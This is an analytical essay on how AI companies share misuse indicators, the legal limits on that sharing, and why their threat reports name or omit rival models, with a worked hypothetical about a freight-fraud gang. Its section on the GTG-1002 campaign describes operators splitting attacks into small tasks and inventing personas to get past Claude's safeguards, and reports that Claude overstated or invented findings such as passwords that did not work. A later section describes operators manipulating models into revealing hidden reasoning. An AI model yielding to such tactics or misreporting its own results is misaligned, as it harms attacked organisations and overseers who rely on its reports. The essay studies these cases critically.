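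AI companies also exchange information with social networks. In August 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp and OpenAI had worked together to disrupt a scam centre in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link inviting people into a WhatsApp chat. They then moved their targets to Telegram and asked them to like TikTok videos, supposedly for money. OpenAI could see the scammers writing the message, and WhatsApp could see the accounts that people reached through the link. Telegram and TikTok would have had records of the later stages.

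Security firms have older channels for sharing threat intelligence, such as the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership organisation. Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which passes warnings among its members. These groups are well suited to sharing domains and malicious files, which any member can search for, but less suited to sharing patterns of prompts, which only an AI provider can look for.

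Several newer projects concern AI but would do little to identify operators. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange, proposed by members of an alliance of more than 120 organisations. It would let companies report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and notify any organisation affected. Its backers are mainly interested in AI agents that do harm unexpectedly, when there may be no human operator to trace. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027. It might eventually set a standard for sharing indicators, but standards bodies don't investigate accounts.

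The US government has set up several channels of its own. In January 2025 CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security. According to Meserole, many developers also have voluntary arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In July 2026 the White House announced a group to bring together AI developers and providers of essential services (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group is to share software vulnerabilities that AI has found, so its members would learn what to repair but not necessarily who was attacking them.

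These efforts are poorly coordinated. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that CISA has no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that much of what the government knows about hostile actors' plans for AI will stay classified, and that government and industry need a permanent centre to combine their information. She considers the channels for cyber threats more developed than those for biological threats, for which she says no established mechanism exists.

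The government has also planned an ISAC specifically for AI. The White House announced the idea in July 2025, but Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that it was still a memo awaiting a decision. Nick Andersen, the CISA official responsible, knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. In July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called for someone to establish such a centre.

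People disagree about whether a new centre would help. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres, and Meserole agrees that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting again. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues for a new centre because AI developers face attacks that ordinary ISACs do not deal with, and because governments do not take part in the Forum's agreement. The proposed centre would include the large cloud companies and national security agencies, but the only AI developers the paper names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If the centre kept to that list, it would still exclude the smaller hosting companies and resellers where many attempts to trace misuse end.

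### Why distillation moved quickly

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel against particular users concerns distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. The Star's fuller version, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), adds that OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Neither version describes what the companies exchanged, so it may have been lists of accounts or only descriptions of suspicious behaviour.

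The cooperation seems to have developed quickly. Google and OpenAI both published documents on distillation on 12 February 2026. Anthropic published its own on 23 February, the same day the Forum issued a brief, and Bloomberg's report followed six weeks later. The Forum had taken 20 months from its founding to reach its first sharing agreement. The difference is partly due to the agreement and legal terms the companies already had in 2026. They may also have started working on distillation before they wrote about it.

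Money is probably a larger part of the explanation. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Alder loses customers when someone copies its model, but the freight gang's false invoices take money from freight companies, so Alder would be using staff time and taking a legal risk to help Birch protect strangers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that OpenAI and Anthropic sought to cooperate over distillation despite well-known tensions between their chief executives.

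Distillation is also easier for providers to investigate together than small-scale fraud is. Copying a model takes an enormous number of requests, and the same few companies have reasons to copy several American models, so an indicator found by one provider is likely to appear at another. A small-time fraudster may have used only one provider.

Financial loss explains the companies' cooperation against distillation better than the danger does. State hackers and biological misuse are safety problems too, but no report describes three rivals cooperating as visibly on those. The companies' safety argument is sound but incomplete. Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its developer publishes the weights. The companies need this argument because the agreement allows members to use shared information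 only for safety and security.

Even here the law is not entirely clear to the companies. In his testimony, Meserole added that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

### One indicator's route from Alder to Birch

The freight gang's case shows how many things have to go right for companies to share information about misuse. Alder bans the gang's account on a Monday. An investigator suspects that the gang also uses Birch and wants to send Birch the gang's throwaway email address, planning conversations and unpublished mail domain.

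Alder's privacy lawyers review the material first. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an email address is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. Companies can share such data to prevent fraud if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, but the regulation sets tighter limits for data about criminal offences. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may disclose the contents of their customers' communications, but gives them more freedom to share basic customer records with other companies. How far the act applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled. The lawyers may therefore let the investigator send the address and the domain but not the conversations, which would leave Birch with less context for judging a match.

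The lawyers also have to consider that a warning could implicate the wrong person. The throwaway address might belong to an innocent freight broker whose mailbox the gang had taken over. If Birch banned the broker because of Alder's message, he could blame both companies. Nobody is likely to sue Alder for failing to warn Birch, so a cautious lawyer has an incentive to send nothing. The Forum also warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

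If the lawyers agree, the investigator still needs a contact at Birch. If both companies are members of the Forum, they have a channel for this, at least for information that the agreement covers. Otherwise the message may go to a general mailbox for abuse complaints, along with thousands of others. A small hosting company may have no investigators.

The message can also fail for technical reasons. Suppose Alder protects the email address by sending only its hash. "Invoices@example.com" and "invoices@example.com" have different hashes, so if Alder hashes addresses as users typed them and Birch lowercases its own first, Birch will find no match even if the gang has an account there. Security firms have a common format, STIX, for describing domains, addresses and files, but AI companies have no equally established way to describe a pattern of prompts.

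In this case a search for the address would fail anyway, because Birch knows only the reseller. The domain is more useful because the gang probably mentioned it when asking Birch's model to write the mailing program. If Birch still has the prompts, it could search them for the domain, find the request under the reseller's account, and ask the reseller which customer sent it.

Suppose the indicator has an 80% chance of getting past each of five obstacles: privacy review, liability, finding a contact, matching formats and Birch's retention period. If the chances are independent, it gets past all five only 33% of the time. A law that removed the liability problem completely would raise this to 41%, but companies could prevent much of the loss themselves by agreeing on a format and a named contact.

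When Birch has finished its search, it should tell Alder the result, even if it found nothing.

### Competition law and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals. A court might object if Alder and Birch exchanged prices or plans for new models, or if they agreed to turn away the same customers. Sharing a fraudster's email address is much less risky, especially if Birch investigates for itself and makes its own decision about a ban.

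Felstead argues that the possibility of an investigation can deter companies even if their fears have little legal basis. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. That year, the US authorities stopped relying on their joint guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000.

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports a separate effort in the Senate. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), however, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This seems particularly plausible for sharing indicators of misuse, because much of the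 legal worry concerns more ambitious projects, such as an agreement among rivals to pause development, which would directly limit what they sell.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some of this sharing by shielding companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the government or with one another. Companies must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act was written for attacks on computer systems, so it fits some kinds of misuse better than others. The server addresses behind the Chinese phishing group's malware would very likely qualify. The freight gang's domain is less certain, because a false invoice deceives a person without breaking into a computer. The cartoons attacking Japan's prime minister would almost certainly not qualify.

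It is also unclear whether the law's existing definitions cover distillation. Michael Daniel, the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks. *AI Integrity* raises a similar doubt about whether the law protects sharing information on data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model.

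The Act's future is also uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with lapses in between. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to renew it for ten years in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill includes the renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to limit the government's dealings with social media companies over what people post. The Trump administration's cyber officials want a renewal without conditions.

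Daniel has seen little change in how much companies share during this period, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. If he is right, established security firms will manage without a permanent law more easily than AI companies that have never shared indicators.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Companies also have to report some serious incidents to governments. The main laws include the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

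| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| What they report | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control |
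| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The freight gang would probably not trigger either duty. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's definition is broader, and a very large fraud might count as serious harm to property, but Alder would also have to know about the losses and connect them with its model. Most influence operations would fit these definitions even less well.

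Even if Alder had to file a report, it would not have to tell Birch, because under both laws the information goes to public authorities. California's emergency office is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, which may reveal trends but will not contain an email address that Birch could search for. A company may have separate duties to customers, for example if someone steals their data, but those don't require it to warn a rival about a banned user.

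Lawmakers could require companies to report misuse, though this would have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, which takes no part in mandatory reporting, argues that broad duties would produce so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to find. It also thinks near misses and early warnings are better suited to voluntary sharing. Its members have an interest in avoiding new obligations, but the concern about volume is reasonable because providers ban many accounts, and most bans would not interest anyone else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. A government could therefore require reports of the most serious cases and leave the rest to a scheme that companies run themselves.

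### Lantern

Lantern, an older scheme, shows what such sharing can achieve. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched it in November 2023. The first participants included Discord, Google, Mega, Meta, Roblox and Snap. When one company finds an offender, it can upload "signals" such as email addresses, usernames, file hashes or the coded words that offenders use. Other participants check these signals against their own platforms. A signal is only a lead, so each company investigates under its own rules before removing an account.

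During Lantern's pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. Meta then reported its findings to Lantern so that other companies could start their own searches. Alder and Birch would need this kind of exchange.

In its annual figures for 2024, the Tech Coalition reported almost 300,000 new signals in Lantern, bringing the total to over a million, and action by participants against more than 100,000 accounts. These figures do not measure how much abuse Lantern prevented, because companies might have found some of those accounts without help, and a single web address can lead to thousands of accounts while many other signals lead to none. They do show that competitors can exchange account-level indicators on a large scale and act on them. Nothing the Forum has published yet shows this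 for AI misuse.

Lantern has advantages that AI companies would lack. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and American companies must report those they find to a national clearing house, so they already have trained staff and procedures. They can also recognise known images by their hashes. A fraudulent invoice may look like a real one, and political comments written with AI may be legal even when the person behind them hides their identity. AI companies would therefore do better to start with fraud than with propaganda. They could first share domains and payment accounts that victims have reported, because other companies can search for these without reading anyone's conversations.

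## Why a company names or omits another company's model

AI companies keep most of what they tell one another private, so outsiders learn about other companies' models mainly from threat reports. Each company decides what to include in its own. Suppose Alder's investigators have drafted a report on the freight gang. They know that a gang member typed "Cedar writes the emails" into Alder's chatbot, and they strongly suspect that the gang also used Birch. A lawyer asks them to take Birch out because they can't prove it. Their manager agrees, worried that Birch's investigators will stop answering messages. Alder's policy staff, who are lobbying for limits on open-weight models, want Cedar in the headline. Alder could publish a report that names Cedar and omits Birch without saying anything false.

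### What each incentive predicts

Companies rarely explain why they left out the name of another company's model. At least six incentives could affect the decision, but for each one, an innocent reason would lead to the same result.

| Incentive | What it predicts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading the blame | Reports mention rivals' models whenever they can | Operators really do combine models |
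| Avoiding a quarrel or lawsuit | Reports refer to "another AI tool" | The company doesn't know the name or isn't sure of it |
| Keeping a peer's cooperation | Reports name outsiders but not fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum | A member can act on a private message, so publicity adds little |
| Supporting a policy position | Reports dwell on Chinese or open-weight models | Many operators use them, and no provider can ban someone who self-hosts |
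| Advertising a model's power or a security product | Reports favour dramatic cases and claims to be first | Defenders most need to hear about new kinds of attack |
| Fear of looking the most misused | Reports are few and short | The company found little misuse or employs few investigators |

These incentives often conflict. A company may name a rival to spread the blame or omit it to get its help, so a critic can find a motive for whatever the company publishes. An innocent explanation is just as easy to find. A critic can learn more by comparing how one company treats similar evidence when its interests differ, and by looking for statements that hurt the company making them.

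One report is rarely enough to show why a company named another company's model. In its October 2025 summary, which discussed operators who use several models, OpenAI named Claude while thanking Anthropic for its reporting. It also named DeepSeek in connection with phishing, on much weaker evidence. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with a fellow Forum member would write this way. But OpenAI might have written the same summary without that motive, because Anthropic had already disclosed Claude's role itself and the phishing group had asked about DeepSeek.

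Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and hopes its September 2026 findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Naming the other models in those cases would have helped their developers do this, but Anthropic mostly described the models by their role. It may have told the developers privately, which would serve the same purpose without embarrassing anyone.

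### OpenAI's report on the data centre campaigns

OpenAI had a stake in the subject of its June 2026 report because it needs new data centres to train and run its models, and because one of the two Chinese campaigns had apparently targeted the company.

In the campaign OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posing as Americans complained on X that AI was raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available. They posted the strips beside links to genuine news stories. The operators of the other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", had ChatGPT draw cartoons criticising American trade policy and told it to show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping.

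OpenAI gave the activity the lowest grade on its scale and found that most of the posts drew little or no visible response. PC Gamer wrote in the headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the operation had "achieved basically nothing".

Other journalists focused more on who might benefit from the report. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and AI supporters that foreigners were meddling in the debate. A developer could use such claims against residents who oppose a data centre for their own reasons. OpenAI did call the debate legitimate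 and wrote that the operators had exploited existing public concerns, but a politician quoting the report could leave that out.

The report also had defenders. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) acknowledged that the campaigns seemed ineffective but said they showed how pro-China actors were testing AI tools. OpenAI made a similar argument and cited a precedent. In 2022 a Chinese propaganda network attacked Lynas, an Australian rare-earths company, over its planned plant in Texas, and later targeted two North American firms. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant concluded that the network meant to damage competitors of China's own industry. The precedent makes a campaign against OpenAI more plausible, but it is not evidence of who ran this one.

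The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, treated the campaigns as a serious threat in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026). It wrote that the operators were working "on behalf of Beijing", whereas OpenAI's report tied neither group directly to the central government.

OpenAI has published many other campaigns that scored 1 or 2, so publishing one with no audience is not in itself a sign of bias. Its choice of emphasis is a better reason to suspect bias. The operators also harassed Chinese dissidents, wrote antisemitic comments and produced material in Italian, Japanese and the form of Chinese used in Taiwan. A publisher with no stake in data centres might have led with the dissidents. OpenAI put "AI debates in the US" in the title and described the data centres as a foundation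 of American technological leadership. It could answer that competition over technology was the most distinctive theme of the second campaign, but the title still emphasises one part of a much broader operation.

OpenAI was more candid about the models than the incentives would predict. It said it was "ironic" that the operators had used American AI instead of Chinese models, and that it could not determine why. A company that wanted to present Chinese models as the main danger had reason to omit that remark. The admission did OpenAI little harm, however, because it could hardly describe activity in ChatGPT's records without saying that the operators had used ChatGPT.

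The remark also goes beyond what those records can establish. The same operators could have used a self-hosted model for other work. OpenAI would never have found a similar campaign that used only Chinese models, so it is not very ironic that the operators it caught were using its product.

OpenAI then added that China's strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. It cited its own February report, published four months earlier. The evidence in that report was unconfirmed status reports from one user, an official describing work in one province. Presenting this account as a national strategy suits OpenAI's position on competition with China. It could also be careless summarising, like the press stories that said the phishing group had used DeepSeek when it had only shown interest in it.

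### GTG-1002 and the charge of marketing

Anthropic's report of November 2025 was mainly about its own model, so it is a test of whether companies use threat reports as advertising. The report described an operation that Anthropic had detected in mid-September, run by a group it named GTG-1002. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the group used Claude Code agents against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agents looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and analysed stolen data. The operators split the attacks into separate tasks and invented personas to get past Claude's safeguards.

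Anthropic had high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. It published no indicators, so a chemical company that read the report could not search its own network for the group's servers or files, and a rival provider could not look for the group among its own customers.

CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, complained that Anthropic's report lacked transparency and was hard for outsiders to validate. He also said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "marketing guff". The site asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

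There are several replies to the complaint about indicators. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and publishing server addresses might have harmed an investigation. Beaumont's point about ordinary tools also weakens the complaint a little, because if the group used the same public hacking programs as everyone else, the programs' file hashes would not have helped identify it. Its server addresses might have, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic has no general rule against publishing indicators, since in September 2026 it published one for the French advertising agency's websites, though an advertising agency is a much less sensitive subject than a foreign intelligence operation.

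The charge that the report was marketing is harder to settle. The report made Claude look powerful, but it also disclosed that state hackers had got past Anthropic's safeguards, and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. These admissions would not help advertise Claude's abilities, but they could advertise Anthropic's honesty. Semafor makes a similar argument in *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic*. It found that such disclosures had strengthened the company's standing as one of the most transparent in AI, and noted that regulators prefer companies to report their own problems. It also cited research suggesting that scandals damage a company's image.

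If Semafor is right, Anthropic worries less than other companies about its models looking the most misused, because it has built its reputation on safety and gets credit for disclosing bad news. A company that competes on price might get bad press for the same disclosure and no credit.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported separate criticism of the estimate of 80 to 90%. Such a figure depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Suppose an agent runs 900 commands while a person uses 100 messages to choose the targets, approve each break-in and decide what to steal. If every command and message counts equally, the agent has done 90% of the work, even though it has made none of the most important decisions. Anthropic could count the commands exactly from its logs, but it could not tell from any log how much thought went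 into a one-word approval.

Some people told CyberScoop or wrote publicly that the report confirmed existing fears about AI and hacking. MITRE also gave the report some standing by cataloguing the campaign. But MITRE compiles its catalogue from public reports, so it organised Anthropic's account without independently confirming it. MITRE also described the group more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

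In 2026 CrowdStrike and others recovered transcripts and logs of AI agents making decisions and running commands during real intrusions, so critics can no longer dismiss Anthropic's account on the ground that models are incapable of this. Those records come from later attacks and do not verify the details of GTG-1002. Beaumont's complaint about the lack of outside validation still stands, because the public evidence for GTG-1002 comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

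### The distillation accusations

In a distillation case, the rival company is the suspected operator, accused of using false accounts to copy the model of the provider writing the report. Providers have been much more willing to name the other company in these cases, although some have published far more evidence than others.

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* covers two early accusations from February 2026. Google described a campaign that had sent Gemini over 100,000 requests and blamed companies and researchers in general terms. OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

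Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, with "high confidence" in each case. Anthropic said it relied on internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and traces of the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. Anthropic did not publish the addresses, but it did tell readers what kinds of evidence it had.

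The campaigns differed greatly in size, and the companies' fame is a poor guide to which was larger. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges with the accounts of DeepSeek, by far the better-known company. Just Security puts MiniMax's at over 13 million, more than 80 times as many.

Just Security considers that OpenAI's memo supports Anthropic's account. In the memo, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and obtain their outputs. This support is useful because OpenAI could directly observe the activity it described, which involved its own models. The memo makes it more likely that DeepSeek was copying American models generally, but it can't confirm Anthropic's count of exchanges or its accusations against the other two firms.

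#### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also disputed DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of obtaining the data.

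The advisory's long lists of copied models make it look more precise than it is. It dates DeepSeek's copying to "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the DeepSeek list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. Either the dates or some of the names must be wrong, unless DeepSeek had access to the models before their release. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have used without a false account.

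These mistakes are a reason not to use the advisory as evidence that a particular company copied a particular model. They do not clear the accused companies, however. A clerk could easily have merged two lists from different periods, and the companies whose models appear in them had made similar accusations from their own logs.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claims the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies agree that distillation is legitimate, so calling it neutral does not answer their main accusation, which concerns false accounts, hidden identities and evasion of bans. The ministry's legal point is stronger, since breaking a provider's terms of service is not necessarily a crime. Its flat denial of the facts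 is hard to weigh because neither the agencies nor the companies have published their evidence in full.

#### The September reports by Anthropic and OpenAI

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation by seven laboratories in China. It named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among them, according to a news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic described the campaign it linked to Alibaba as the largest.

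Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their own customers' prompts to Claude, then passing off Claude's answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). The prompts reportedly included sensitive military and government data. If the accusation is true, a hacker who used a Chinese company's service may sometimes have received Claude's answers without knowing it. A transcript from the hacker's server would then name the wrong model, and the matching record would be in Anthropic's logs under one of the laboratory's accounts.

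OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September, with much less support. Operators had manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their protected reasoning, the hidden working a model does before it answers. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. It saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

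That averages four prompts per user over the two days, too few for any one account's prompts to reveal much about its owner. To link the accounts, OpenAI would have needed something they had in common, such as payments, connections or sign-up details. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" but that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for this attribution in OpenAI's post. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

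Readers therefore can't tell whether the core cluster contained 50 users or 10,000. OpenAI was also more cautious about what the operators were doing than about who they were. It called the activity "consistent with" distillation, which leaves open whether anyone used the extracted reasoning to train a model.

OpenAI's security argument is reasonable, since Moonshot could avoid whatever clue had exposed it if it learned what the clue was. But OpenAI could have named the kind of clue without giving details, as Anthropic had done seven months earlier. Anthropic's and the agencies' accusations against Moonshot make OpenAI's more believable. They also made OpenAI's accusation easier to publish, because a company takes less risk in accusing a firm that the company's own government has already named.

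#### Policy interests

Anthropic's accusations supported a policy position it already held. It said the copying undermined American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI, and called for rapid action by companies and governments. Fortune (2026) reported the accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025 with authors who had accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books to train its models. The settlement weakens Anthropic's standing to object to copying, but it has no bearing on whether the company's logs support its accusations.

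Companies' accusations soon appeared in policy papers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, argued that distillation lets Chinese developers lock in the gains from each new American model. Its examples included MiniMax, which it described as one of the companies Anthropic had accused. It also cited an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House found deliberate, industrial-scale copying by foreign entities, mostly in China.

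Anthropic, the White House, CNAS and the agencies may not be four independent sources. The government may have had its own intelligence, but the American developers were an obvious source for anyone writing about requests to their models. When a later document repeats a company's finding, the finding gains authority even though there is no new evidence for it.

### Whether victims name rivals more readily

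Anthropic's September 2026 report allows a fairly direct comparison because it covers both kinds of case. Anthropic named the Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying Claude, but not the models that other operators had combined with Claude, even where it had probably seen the names in their code.

OpenAI's reports show a similar difference. In October 2025, it said only that the Russian video makers had used "other models". In September 2026, as the victim, it named Moonshot without publishing its reasons. In the same report, OpenAI said other AI models had the same vulnerability, but Johnson's account does not identify them. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold those names, since listing models with an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It gave the information to the Frontier Model Forum instead.

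Two cases don't fit this pattern. Google was a victim in February 2026 but named nobody, although the campaign against it was close in size to the one Anthropic blamed on DeepSeek. Google may not have known who was responsible. OpenAI named DeepSeek in the phishing case, though the phishing had done it no particular harm.

Companies also treat the two cases differently because a report on distillation has little content unless it identifies who did the copying, while a report on propaganda can identify the operator without identifying every program the operator used. The evidence differs too, since a company investigating a copied model can examine the suspect's accounts and payments in its own records, but it usually learns about an operator's second model from a prompt or a piece of code.

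The accused companies are also all Chinese, and none belongs to the Forum. A company that cared only about harm to itself would be just as willing to name an American rival. None of these accusations involves an American rival, so we cannot tell from them whether OpenAI would publicly accuse Google or Anthropic on the same evidence. I doubt it would, but the lack of such a case is only weak evidence for that, because American rivals may not be doing this on a comparable scale.

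Victims seem to name rivals more readily, probably mostly because the rival is the suspect and the victim has better evidence. Money and policy help explain why the victims went to Congress and the press when they could have banned the accounts quietly.

### How reporting distorts the count

Even if every report were accurate, the reports together could give a false picture of which models operators use. The number of published cases depends on three things:

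published cases = operations × chance of detection × chance of publication

In this invented example, operators used Alder, Birch and self-hosted copies of Cedar in 100 operations each. The providers of Alder and Birch are equally good at finding misuse, but Birch's provider publishes far less of what it finds. Investigators rarely discover a self-hosted copy of Cedar, but they publish half the cases they find.

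| Model | Operations | Chance of detection | Chance of publication | Published cases | Share of published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 60% | 50% | 30 | 73% |
| Birch | 100 | 60% | 10% | 6 | 15% |
| Cedar | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 12% |

Operators used all three models equally, but Alder appears in nearly three quarters of the 41 cases. Its lead over Birch comes entirely from its willingness to publish. A journalist who counted the cases might mistakenly call Alder criminals' favourite model.

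Alder could improve its image without reducing misuse. If it published only 10% of its cases, as Birch does, its published total would fall to 6 and its share to 35%. If Birch instead became as open as Alder, Birch's published cases would rise from 6 to 30, and journalists could report a fivefold increase in misuse. Cedar's share would fall to 8%, and readers might wrongly conclude that criminals were abandoning open-weight models.

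In principle, a researcher can reverse the calculation by dividing Alder's 30 cases by 0.6 and then by 0.5 to get the original 100 operations. But the chance of detection is a guess, because nobody can directly observe the operations that investigators missed. For Cedar, a small change in that guess greatly changes the estimate. If investigators find 5% of the operations that use Cedar, not 10%, the same five published cases imply 200 operations instead of 100.

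The chance that a company publishes a case is easier to learn, because each company knows how many cases it found. If Alder and Birch both disclosed that they had found 60, readers would see that the gap between their published counts came from how often each company publishes what it finds. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as a case.

When an operation uses several models, a count of uses by model also depends on whether the report names the second model. Suppose ten of the operations in Alder's reports also used Cedar, and Alder named it in two. Anyone counting models from those reports would record two uses of Cedar and miss eight. The 119 incidents with a named model on Miessler's site have gone through the same stages, so their proportions can't be treated as shares of actual use.

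### Possible remedies

The critics of the GTG-1002 report mainly wanted Anthropic to publish evidence that others could check. Similarly, a company that names another company's model can publish its basis for each name. Anthropic's February 2026 post shows that a company can describe its kinds of evidence without publishing every address. Outsiders still can't verify such a description, but they can ask better questions about it. Having to write one may also help the company notice when its evidence is weak. To write one, OpenAI would have had to decide, for instance, whether Moonshot was behind most of the suspicious users or only a few.

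A company could also notify a developer before naming it. Security researchers already do this with software flaws, usually giving the maker time to respond before they publish. If Alder told Birch two weeks in advance that it planned to mention Birch's model, Birch could search its logs for the gang's mail domain and confirm or correct the claim. Cedar's developer would have no logs to search, but it could point out a version number that never existed. If the agencies had checked release dates with the American developers, they might have caught the impossible dates in their advisory.

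Giving a developer notice is riskier when the developer is the suspect, because it could destroy evidence or change its methods. A provider can reduce the risk by waiting until it has banned the accounts. OpenAI accused Moonshot two months after stopping the campaign, so it had time to ask for a response first and may have done so. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment when the accusation came out.

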